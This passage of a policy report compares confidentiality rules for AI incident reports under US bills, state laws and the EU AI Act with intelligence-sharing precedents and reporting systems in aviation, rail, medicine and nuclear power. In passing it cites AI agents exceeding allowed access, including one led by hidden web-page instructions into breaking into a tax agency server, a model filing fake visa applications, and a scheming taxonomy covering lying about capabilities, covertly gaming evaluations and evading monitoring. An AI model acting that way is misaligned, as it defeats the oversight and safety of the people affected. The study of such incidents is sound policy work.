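Neither bill was close to passing in early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. Instead, Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who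 has not agreed to the changes. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which Democrats will control both chambers.

The rewrite also affects whose confidentiality rules apply. The July text would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers, and Trahan's summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Trahan's 19 November outline would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers might then have to report the same incident to federal and state authorities under different confidentiality rules.

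### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must report to the regulator in the country where the incident happened, within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents.

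The code of practice for general-purpose AI turns "undue delay" into similar deadlines and adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. It also calls for much more detail than SB 53 does, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and relevant data on near misses. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to report this information.

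Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. But these duties do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. An EU regulator can therefore warn the public about a faulty system, although it should leave out trade secrets that the warning does not need. The EU's general rules on product supervision go further and require national regulators to publish information that they consider relevant to protecting users.

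Article 78 also allows the EU and its member states to send confidential information to regulators in other countries, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should seek such an arrangement, because the AI Office will receive information that would be useful to American officials. Those officials could then receive a report that a developer had sent only to the EU, and Article 78 would give the developer no right to object.

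Article 78 requires prior consultation in only one narrow case. The rule covers information that national authorities have exchanged confidentially, with each other or with the Commission, about certain high-risk systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use in the areas of biometrics, law enforcement, and migration and border control. If disclosing this information would jeopardise public and national security interests, nobody may disclose it without first consulting the national authority that supplied it and the deployer, meaning the police force or other public body that uses the system.

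Suppose a face-recognition system used by the French police misidentifies someone, and the French regulator tells its German counterpart in confidence. If revealing the details would endanger security, Article 78 requires the German regulator to consult the French regulator and the French police before disclosing them. It does not require their agreement, and the German regulator would not have to consult the company that built the system.

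Under EU law, a regulator must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure on it, such as an order to withdraw a system. The AI Act extends this right to developers of general-purpose models, but the right does not cover a decision to share a developer's report. The closest thing to a right to be consulted about the report comes from the EU's general law on access to documents, which applies only when someone requests a document.

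### Voluntary channels in the United States

The practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published in October 2026 let companies report incidents and near misses to any of the three agencies. According to Hoefer, the agencies want companies to take these internal steps: preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. A company that follows this advice will have a large file on every incident and must decide how much of it to send to the agencies.

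Hoefer's account does not mention any confidentiality terms for these channels, and voluntary guidance cannot create a new exemption from public-records law. Protection therefore depends on existing statutes and varies by agency. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its own activities. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, can protect some reports under the 2002 infrastructure law. NIST must rely mainly on the exemption for confidential business information. A company worried about journalists obtaining its report would have reason to choose the NSA, although the report might then circulate among the intelligence agencies.

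The definitions could also cause a report to go to the wrong channel. According to Hoefer, an event is not a "control incident" if its primary cause was an adversary directing the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. Alder's incident would therefore be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, even though Alder's own agent broke into the tax agency. The two kinds of incident would look the same to the tax agency.

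The White House's process is less developed. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is designing the process companies would use to report breaches and other incidents. Jay Clayton, who leads the force and is also director of national intelligence, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

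The force does not appear to have published any confidentiality terms, and its public statements could support either approach. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and the government, which usually requires some privacy. But the force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by calling for full transparency and warning that it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. If reports went to a defence or intelligence office, officials could also classify them.

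NIST is still planning its longer-term guidance. After a May workshop with more than 400 participants, it proposed updating its existing guides on incident response and on sharing cyber threat information, according to ExecutiveGov. The guide on sharing already advises organisations to agree in advance what they will share, with whom and under what conditions. Following that advice for AI incidents would be a simple form of qualified disclosure.

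An August 2026 CircleID commentary by Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, discusses a private alternative, the Linux Foundation's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry body, drafted the proposal. Companies would report their findings to one another confidentially, and the exchange might eventually publish some of them, subject to safety considerations.

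Accascina proposes publishing the lessons by default and keeping the individual reports confidential, with narrow, time-limited, reviewable exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not be the only one to decide whether publication was safe. This amounts to a right to be consulted, and it is clearer than anything in the American statutes and bills. A reader of the commentary objected that lawmakers would struggle to offer AI companies immunity so soon after a series of containment failures. Accascina conceded the point, but thought that even a common system of record would be an improvement.

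### Who decides, and who gets a hearing

The table compares the official texts and channels.

| Text or channel | Status in December 2026 | Who may receive the report | Access for the public | Developer's say over sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Exempt from state public-records law; anonymised annual report from 2027 | None; officials must weigh trade secrets and security |
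| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Possibly similar to California | Possibly similar to California | No known consultation right |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Possibly similar, with tighter limits on internal-use assessments | Possibly similar to California | No known consultation right |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not law; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed | Other agencies, under the same limits; ten members of Congress are told | Exempt from all public-records laws; no public summary | None, but nobody may use the report against the developer |
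| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not law; Trahan is rewriting it | Commerce staff who need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | No specific exemption for incident reports; anonymised annual report from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | Article 55 in force | Commission, national authorities, some foreign regulators | Warnings allowed; general access rules apply | None under Article 78; general access rules often require consultation |
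| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | The three agencies; further sharing unclear | Depends on the agency | Unclear |
| Super Intelligence Force | Recommendations due on 1 February 2027 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a minimal form of qualified disclosure, in which officials may share reports under conditions that limit only what officials do. None of the texts with known terms gives the developer a veto over sharing or a general right to be consulted first, or even told. Apart from the EU's narrow rule for police and similar bodies, consultation appears only in the general procedures for handling requests from the public.

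When reports are compulsory, the main remaining reason to promise confidentiality is to encourage companies to be frank. Among the US texts, the Moran bill would provide the strongest confidentiality and require the most revealing reports. SB 53 offers less protection but requires very little information. The FRONTIER Act's confidentiality rules are harder to defend because the Under Secretary could require more detail by regulation, yet the reports would have no specific exemption from public-records requests and could go to dozens of state offices. Companies might respond by reporting only the minimum the rules require.

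US AI incident laws and bills are weaker on warnings, since none with known terms requires the agency that receives a report to warn other developers or victims. Congress could copy the 2022 cyber-reporting law, which does include such a duty. Without that duty, the developer loses control of its report, and the people at risk may not benefit.

The state definitions probably would not cover Alder's incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive Alder. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so Alder's lawyers could argue either way. The Moran bill probably would cover the incident, because the agent gained unauthorised access to a system. Commerce could then warn Birch if it thought the flaw endangered public safety. Commerce would find it harder to justify warning a foreign tax agency about its default password on grounds of national security or American public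 safety. If the agency had been in an EU country whose regulators received a report, Article 78 would not have stopped them from warning it.

These laws also weaken any nondisclosure agreement a developer negotiates separately. From January 2027, a developer that has a grave incident might have to report it to three states and the EU, and a nondisclosure agreement with CAISSI would protect only CAISSI's copy of the report. If the FRONTIER Act passed in its July form, Commerce could not promise to keep its copy from the state attorneys general, because the statute would entitle them to it.

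Officials could add a consultation step without waiting for legislators. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary write procedures for handling reports, and the Moran bill would require the Secretary to set up safeguards for sensitive information within 180 days. Those procedures or safeguards could include a few days' notice to the developer, except in emergencies. California doesn't need a new rule, because officials who have to weigh a company's trade secrets can ask the company what they are.

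## Government secrecy as a precedent: originator control and the third-party rule

Most AI incident laws give a developer no say over who else reads its report, but governments often give one another that say over the secrets they share. Intelligence services have for decades shared secrets on the condition that the recipient asks before passing them on, which makes this practice the obvious precedent for a developer that wants a veto. Two public inquiries and a long court case have examined what happened when officials misread, ignored or fought over the rules.

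### Classification and controlled information

A classification level ranks a secret by the harm its release could do. American officials mark information "confidential" if a leak could damage national security, "secret" if the damage could be serious and "top secret" if it could be exceptionally grave. The British and European scales start lower. Pistillo and Stix's comparison shows that the EU's lowest level covers information whose release could be "disadvantageous" to the EU or a member state. To read a classified document, an official generally needs both a security clearance and a reason to know its contents. Governments can further restrict the most sensitive subjects through special access programmes, which can exclude people who have the right clearance.

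President Obama's 2009 order on classification has two limits that matter for incident reports. It covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials could classify their own analysis of an incident but usually not the developer's internal files. It also forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment to a person or organisation, or restrain competition. Embarrassment and competition are two of the main reasons a developer might want its report kept secret.

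Sensitive information that does not qualify for classification can become "controlled unclassified information". A 2010 order created this category to replace the inconsistent labels that agencies had invented. It includes confidential business information, so it would probably cover most incident reports sent to CAISSI. Agencies may share controlled information with anyone who needs it for a lawful government purpose, unless the agency that applied the label adds a restriction, such as barring foreign nationals.

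Only classification keeps sensitive findings out of public-records releases by itself, although Pistillo and Stix expect this kind of protection to do the same. The 2010 order says that the "controlled" label has no bearing on whether an agency must release a document under the Freedom of Information Act, so the agency still needs an exemption to withhold it.

### Who may pass a secret on

In addition to a classification level, American intelligence agencies give some reports the marking "originator controlled", or ORCON, which limits sharing even among cleared readers. Staff at the recipient's headquarters can read an ORCON report but need the originator's permission to send it further. The rule exists mainly to protect sources, because the agency that wrote the report may be the only one that knows which detail would expose an informant. Under a milder version, recipients need permission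 only to share the report outside the executive branch.

American agencies no longer need permission to share most of the classified documents they receive from each other. Before the 2009 order took effect, an agency needed the originating agency's consent to pass classified information to a third agency. Under the order, it can share the information with any cleared official who needs it, unless the originator has marked the document to require permission.

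Consent remains the norm between countries. Under the third-party rule, which British officials call the control principle, an intelligence service does not pass on a partner's information without that partner's permission. Some governments have also written this requirement into treaties. The EU and the United Kingdom, for example, have agreed not to disclose each other's classified information without prior written approval, and to let only people with security clearance see it. American rules presume that the unauthorised release of a foreign government's information damages national security, but they make no such presumption about a company's information.

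Consultation is more common when someone requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act. If an agency wrote a record that contains information important to another agency, it usually consults the other agency and then makes its own decision. If the other agency wrote the record, the first usually refers the request to that agency, which then decides. If the same distinction applied to AI incident reports, a developer would have more control over its own report than over the government's notes about it.

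| Rule | Who decides on onward disclosure | The developer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| American classified information with no special marking | The agency that holds it | No right |
| ORCON marking | The originator | Consent right |
| Milder ORCON marking | The holder inside the executive branch; the originator outside it | Consent right outside the federal government only |
| Third-party rule | The foreign partner | Consent right |
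| Freedom of Information Act request for a record that affects another agency | The agency that wrote the record, after hearing the other | Consultation right |
| Emergency disclosure of classified information | The head of the agency that holds it, who then tells the originator | Notice right |

The emergency rule closely resembles the override that a qualified disclosure agreement needs. When there is an imminent threat to life, the head of a US agency can disclose classified information to people without clearance. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and promptly report the disclosure to the originator. If intelligence agencies can accept this for secrets that might expose a source, a developer can probably accept it for a flaw in a browsing tool.

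### A restriction that nobody tried to lift

The 9/11 Commission (2004) criticised rules that require officials to show a "need to know" before they can receive information. Such rules assume that someone can work out in advance who will need the information. The case of the hijacker Khalid al Mihdhar shows how this assumption can fail.

On 11 June 2001, an FBI analyst met agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. The analyst, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "Jane", had read National Security Agency (NSA) reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The agents would have recognised the facility from investigating the bombings of two American embassies. But a caveat on the reports barred anyone from sharing them with criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office, and Jane did not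 mention the link. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not mention it, later explaining that CIA analysts were not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

The caveat was not strictly originator control, because the Justice Department, not the NSA, had the power to give permission. It still worked like a consent right, and it covered far more than it needed to. In December 1999, Attorney General Janet Reno had approved surveillance of three Americans abroad on condition that criminal investigators did not see the results without permission. According to the notes of the 9/11 Commission, the NSA found it too complicated to work out which reports drew on that surveillance, so it put the caveat on all its reporting about Bin Ladin. Reno's condition did not apply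 to the reports on Mihdhar.

Jane never asked the Justice Department for permission. She apparently did not realise that one of the agents in the room was an intelligence agent, whom she could have told without permission. When the FBI began looking for Mihdhar in late August, she told a criminal agent who wanted to help that he could not take part and had to destroy his copy of the message about the search, although the NSA had already approved passing its information to him. He replied that "someday someone will die". The FBI gave the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The commission thought that a better-resourced search might have found Mihdhar and another hijacker, but only with luck as well as skill.

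A veto can therefore do harm even when its holder would have agreed to share. Alder quickly consented to an anonymous warning for Birch, and many developers would probably do the same. But an official must first realise that a warning might be useful and decide it is worth asking for consent. CAISSI is much smaller than the American intelligence agencies, so its staff are less likely to misunderstand a restriction that a colleague applied, but they may be just as reluctant to ask a company for permission on a hunch.

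The NSA's blanket caveat also has a counterpart in AI. A developer that can mark parts of its report as confidential saves time by marking everything, and it suffers none of the harm if the agency then fails to warn someone.

The commission found that officials had the same lopsided incentives, because they risked criminal, civil and internal penalties for sharing information improperly but faced no punishment for failing to share it. An American official who receives an AI incident report is in a similar position, because leaking a trade secret is a crime, but most laws do not penalise a failure to warn.

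As a remedy, the commission proposed that agencies separate information from its sources when they first write a report. The most shareable version would come first, and readers could request more detail, which would leave a record of who had seen what. This reverses the usual tearline format, which puts the secret part at the top and the shareable part below. An AI developer following this approach would open its report with a short warning that the agency could send out at once, and put the timeline and root cause in a restricted section. Alder could have written such a warning about the browsing tool on day 1, before anyone knew that Birch used it too.

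### Sharing without conditions: Maher Arar

A Canadian case shows the opposite danger. In September 2002, American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, as he passed through New York. They sent him to Syria, where his captors interrogated and tortured him. A Canadian inquiry led by a judge, Dennis O'Connor, later found no evidence that Arar had committed an offence or threatened Canada's security.

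According to the Arar Commission, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) became interested in Arar because he met the target of a terrorism investigation at an Ottawa café, and they wanted to interview him as a witness. RCMP policy required officers to check that information was relevant and reliable before sharing it, but they gave American agencies the entire investigation database without doing so. Some of the information they shared about Arar was inaccurate. They also asked American customs to watch for him and his wife, whom they described without any basis as "Islamic Extremist individuals" suspected of links to al-Qaeda.

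None of this information carried written caveats, which RCMP policy also required. The inquiry concluded that American officials very likely relied on it when they detained Arar and sent him to Syria. It could not tell whether the customs request played a part, because the American, Jordanian and Syrian governments declined to give evidence.

A caveat would not have physically stopped American officials from using the information, but the inquiry found that omitting one increased the risk of uses the RCMP would not have approved. The ninth recommendation in the Arar Commission's *List of Recommendations Arising from Factual Inquiry* was that the RCMP should never share information from national security investigations without written caveats stating precisely which institutions may see it and what they may do with it.

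This is a stronger argument for limiting who receives a report and how they use it than for giving its originator a veto over sharing. It also shows that confidentiality can protect the people a report describes as well as its author. An AI incident report may name the engineer who approved a test or a user whose account an agent misused, and early reports are often wrong. An agency that forwarded the whole file to the police or a foreign government could seriously harm someone who had no say in the agreement. Consulting the developer would catch some errors but not all, since a company might prefer an account that blames one employee.

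Secrecy did not protect Arar, because Canadian officials leaked confidential and sometimes inaccurate information about him to journalists to damage his reputation or to protect themselves or the government. A developer with a consent right could do something similar by publishing its own version of an incident while refusing to let the agency publish a different one. An agreement could prevent this by ending the consent right for any topic the developer discusses in public.

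The government also disputed how much of the inquiry's report the public could read. It asked Canada's Federal Court to keep some passages secret, partly because of the third-party rule. The judge applied a three-step test from an earlier case, asking whether the information was relevant, whether disclosing it would harm national security or international relations, and whether the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. The court kept some of the information secret and allowed other parts to be disclosed. In a terrorism case the same year, another judge of that court held that the government could not rely on the third-party rule unless it had asked the foreign source for permission. In Canada, a partner's right to refuse is a strong reason for secrecy but does not guarantee it.

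The litigation was so slow that the court settled some of the disputes only after the inquiry had reported, according to IRPP's *Arar*, a study published by a Canadian think tank. By then the government had accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations, and it later paid Arar about 10.5 million Canadian dollars.

### Publishing a partner's secrets: Binyam Mohamed

The British courts faced a more direct conflict with the rule. Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was in American custody at Guantánamo Bay. He said that interrogators had tortured him and that British officials had been involved. He went to the High Court to obtain evidence from the British government, and the court gave judgment on 21 August 2008. It left out of the published version seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British officials about his treatment.

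The foreign secretary argued that publishing the paragraphs would infringe the control principle. The High Court decided in October 2009 to publish them anyway, and in *Mohamed v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2010), all three Court of Appeal judges upheld that decision. The Foreign Office then released the paragraphs. In a statement that appears in Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010), the government said that it accepted the decision in light of disclosures in an American court, and that the judgment had upheld the control principle.

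The defence analyst Michael Clarke, in *Judgment undermines intelligence co-operation*, thought that this distinction would not impress American intelligence services. In Clarke's view, countries share little valuable information unless the recipient is bound to keep it secret. This is the strongest argument for a consent right, and it holds even if the partner is wrong about the danger of a particular disclosure, because one surprise may be enough to make the partner more cautious about sharing anything else.

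Parliament responded to the concern with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stopped courts from ordering the government to disclose intelligence material in claims like Mohamed's, where someone seeks evidence of another party's wrongdoing. The intelligence alliance between Britain and the United States survived the judgment, but outsiders cannot know what American officials may have stopped sharing.

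Mohamed's case is the closest of the three to an AI incident, because the paragraphs described alleged wrongdoing by the country that wanted them kept secret. A developer that vetoes the release of its own incident report is in a similar position. The British judges did not let the originator's wishes settle the matter, but their decision was easier because much of the information was already public in the United States. Without that disclosure, the control principle might well have kept the paragraphs secret. A journalist or victim seeking an AI incident report could face the same difficulty, since they would need to know roughly what it said to persuade a court to release it.

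### Applying the regimes to AI

Pistillo and Stix would use government secrecy rules to protect findings about dangerous capabilities. They propose breaking each capability down into the simpler skills it depends on. For scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend, the early skills include reasoning about the existence of oversight. Later ones include lying about capabilities, and the last before the danger threshold is gaming evaluations without anyone noticing.

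Developers would tell a government AI institute when a model acquired one of these skills, before releasing the model. The institute would protect its findings more strictly as the model approached the danger line, first marking them as controlled and eventually classifying them. It could require selected company employees to obtain security clearances and discuss the most sensitive findings only with them. Institutes in different countries would also alert one another if the recipient could keep the information secure. Pistillo and Stix favor secrecy because malicious actors could learn from a finding what to look for, and because news of a breakthrough could push rival developers to take more risks.

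Pistillo and Stix write about capability findings before a model's release and say that they do not focus on incidents after it. Keeping a finding about an unreleased model secret leaves few outsiders exposed, but after an incident, victims, customers and other developers may need to act. Pistillo and Stix propose a gradient in which the most serious findings reach the fewest people. Applied to incidents, it would restrict the warnings that often need to reach the most people. Their proposal could still work for incidents if officials classified only the details that would help an attacker and left the warning unclassified.

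Some events, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, would be both a capability finding and an incident. Under the scheming example, this would be close to the danger line and could justify classification. In California it could also be a critical safety incident that the developer must report. If federal officials classified their analysis of the event, state officials without clearances would have the company's plain statement of what happened, but could not read the federal government's view of how dangerous it was.

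*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) covers the next step, in which the British and American institutes decide what to tell a network of similar institutes in other countries. Thurnherr first considers whether sharing would build trust, agreement or technical capacity, then whether the information is commercially sensitive, and finally whether a leak could help a rival or a malicious actor. These questions produce three tiers.

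| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early safety research, detailed testing methods, forecasts of capabilities, test results for released models | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Companies' cyber incident reports, test results for unreleased models, model weights | Do not share with the network by default; perhaps share with a trusted ally |

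Cyber incident reports are in the most restricted tier because a detailed account of a breach could show thieves how to steal a model. Thurnherr allows that the institutes could share less detailed versions. The tiers have no separate category for incidents in which an AI system misbehaves without an attacker, such as Anthropic's visa applications. Reports of these incidents would usually reveal less about a company's defences, so many would probably belong in the middle tier, at least once the developer had fixed the fault.

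Thurnherr's tiers rank information by the risk of sharing it and take much less account of the harm of withholding it from a particular country. If a flaw has already affected a hospital in Kenya, the Kenyan government has a stronger claim to the report than any general category would reflect. The network's members also have very different relationships with the United States and Britain, so a single decision for all of them will be too strict for some and too lax for others. A third-party rule would help because each recipient would promise not to pass the report on.

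### Is a developer like an intelligence service?

The precedent fits AI developers in some respects. A leading developer knows things about its models that no government could easily find out, and it can stop sharing them. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information after an institute shares too much, and that the institute may not know what to ask for. Because there are few leading developers, an institute that lost the trust of one would also lose a large part of its information.

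But a developer is subject to the law of the state it reports to. A country cannot order a foreign intelligence service to hand over a file, so it must accept the service's terms or go without. A legislature can require a company to report, as California has done. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) goes further and proposes letting an agency examine the AI system, including some of its internal workings, to find the cause of an incident. Thurnherr accepts that a cooperative relationship with companies may matter less if institutes gain such powers.

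The analogy is therefore strongest when the developer is foreign. Singapore has less power over Anthropic than the United States does, and most of what it learns about Anthropic's incidents will depend on the company's goodwill. A small country like Singapore might reasonably give the developer a right to consent before its reports are shared, which the United States has no need to offer. The country's laws could still require reports of incidents that harm people in its territory.

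A developer also benefits from staying silent. Intelligence services have their own reasons to hide failures, as the Arar leaks show, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the 2009 American order forbids officials to classify information to spare an organisation embarrassment, so a developer with an unrestricted veto would have more freedom to hide its mistakes than the CIA officially has.

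Finally, the developer is often the cause of the harm it reports. An intelligence service usually reports on someone else and needs secrecy to protect a source, who may be in danger if the report leaks. After an AI incident, the people in danger are more likely to be outsiders, and secrecy can increase the danger to them. The theft of a model's weights would be an exception. The developer would then be a victim and its report would describe its own defences, so requiring its consent before the technical details are shared further would be much easier to justify.

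Reciprocity also helps enforce the third-party rule. Intelligence services constantly exchange information, so each holds the other's secrets and can retaliate for a breach by sharing less. An AI institute might give a developer test results or warnings in return for its reports, but the institute has few secrets that the developer could threaten to reveal.

Governments could still use the third-party rule for its original purpose, sharing information between states. CAISSI could give a foreign institute an incident report on the condition that the institute ask permission before passing it on. CAISSI could consult the developer before answering each request, without giving it a veto, and could refuse requests that seemed likely to lead to a leak.

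This arrangement could easily delay warnings to the people who most need them. In the Alder example, an ordinary third-party caveat on the warning would stop the foreign institute from telling its own country's tax agency about the default password until CAISSI gave permission. The Arar inquiry's recommendation suggests a simple solution. The caveat could name the tax agency as a permitted recipient and state that it may use the information to secure its server and identify the copied files.

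## Evidence from reporting systems in other industries

Like an AI regulator, safety agencies in other industries want frank reports from people and companies whose mistakes they, or a court, could punish. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and road transport have handled secrecy in different ways, and a few of their reporting systems have changed their rules, so researchers can sometimes compare reporting before and after the change.

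### Aviation reports that go to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

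The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect safety reports itself. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) describes a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft that ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA revoked its promise of immunity after about a year, then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. In May 1975 it started another programme, which again waived penalties for most people who reported. Pilots' and controllers' organisations still distrusted the FAA, partly because they thought it had manipulated or omitted data from an earlier joint study, and few reports arrived.

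In April 1976 the FAA handed the collection of incident reports to NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. Reports rose about tenfold, a figure that appears to come from the head of the controllers' union, who was defending the system before Congress. The waiver of penalties existed before and after the move, so the change of recipient probably mattered a great deal. But the FAA also agreed to remove airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database, and the industry's organisations then urged their members to report.

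Each report comes with a strip bearing the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for clarification. They then return the strip, remove anything else that could identify the reporter and destroy the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Pilots and others who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have no say over how NASA uses their reports. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and sends alerts to organisations that can fix the problem. In one early case, two pilots separately reported that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them over high ground at 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. ASRS has more in common with qualified disclosure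 than with nondisclosure because it withholds the reporter's identity but shares the safety information without asking for consent.

ASRS does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. NASA forwards them, with the reporter's name, to accident investigators or the Justice Department. The ASRS record is therefore evidence about near misses and minor violations. An AI reporting system with the same rules might not protect Alder, because Alder's agent broke into a government server.

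In 1979 the FAA tried to end the waiver of penalties for everyone involved in an incident reported to NASA. It said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. The chairman of the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about them in time. The two sides compromised, and the waiver now covers only the person who reports the incident, and only if the FAA has not found that person in violation during the previous five years.

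Reporting grew after the change, from about 5,000 reports a year just before it. By the mid-1990s ASRS had received 297,000 reports in 19 years, an average of more than 15,000 a year, according to Reynard in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. Air traffic also grew, which would have raised the number of reports anyway. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought that such a system could perhaps start without a waiver of penalties, but that a ban on using the reports themselves as evidence was essential.

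ASRS has not issued more alerts as it has received more reports. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, or about 43 a month, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Some of the extra reports are duplicates, since several crew members may describe the same event, and airlines' own programmes now forward reports to NASA electronically. A large collection can also reveal trends that no single report would. But an AI agency could easily overestimate the value of its confidentiality rules if it judged them only by the number of reports.

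### The same model on the railways

NASA runs a similar system for American railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System. Its promises closely resemble those of ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. None of the largest freight railways joined until Norfolk Southern began a trial in 2024, after one of its trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic chemicals.

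A pilot can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System without the airline's approval, but a railway has to join the equivalent rail system before its staff can use it. Railways that stayed out lost little, because no law required them to take part. AI developers would be in the same position under a voluntary scheme, and a trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality might not be enough to persuade them to join.

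### Airlines that report on themselves

Under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees submit safety reports to a committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually a union. When the FAA receives these reports, federal law exempts them from public-records requests, but this protection does not extend to lawsuits. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal judge ordered the airline to give the victims' families its employees' reports.

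These programmes are hard to judge by the number of reports alone. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports that year in its programme for charter operators, fewer than the year before. The foundation thinks the fall may reflect safer flying, but it is also watching for "reporting fatigue", which would lower the count too.

A separate programme lets airlines disclose their own violations, and the FAA usually waives the fine if the airline fixes the problem. This is closer to what an AI developer would do, since the company reports on itself. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline let it keep flying them for several days afterwards, and inspectors later found cracks in six. Two FAA inspectors told Congress about this, and the FAA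 proposed a fine of $10.2 million in 2008.

The FAA office received the report through the disclosure programme but did not act properly, and outsiders learned of this only because the office's own staff objected. Wei and Heim warn that a similarly close relationship between AI developers and their regulator could raise concerns about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

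### Hospitals and nuclear plants

Two American industries share incident reports through confidential systems that mostly bypass the regulator. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send accounts of medical errors to private patient safety organisations, which analyse them and advise the hospitals. Patients' lawyers and journalists generally cannot obtain these accounts. The government publishes statistics from a national database that contains no names.

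The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that most of these thought it helped prevent errors. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court. The hospitals' opinions and the doctors' stated intentions don't show whether errors fell or reporting rose.

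The 2005 law leaves the patient's medical record available, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the law to withhold incident records that the state required them to keep. The 2022 cyber-reporting law similarly distinguishes between a company's report and its underlying records.

The nuclear industry set up its system for sharing reports after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As with TWA 514, there had been a warning. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor, and the operators there had misread the situation much as those at Three Mile Island later did. The lesson had not reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and circulates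 confidential incident reports among them.

INPO gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission copies of some reports on the condition that the commission would not release them without INPO's consent. This condition is probably the closest precedent for giving a developer a veto over the release of an incident report. When a campaign group requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, the commission refused, and in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

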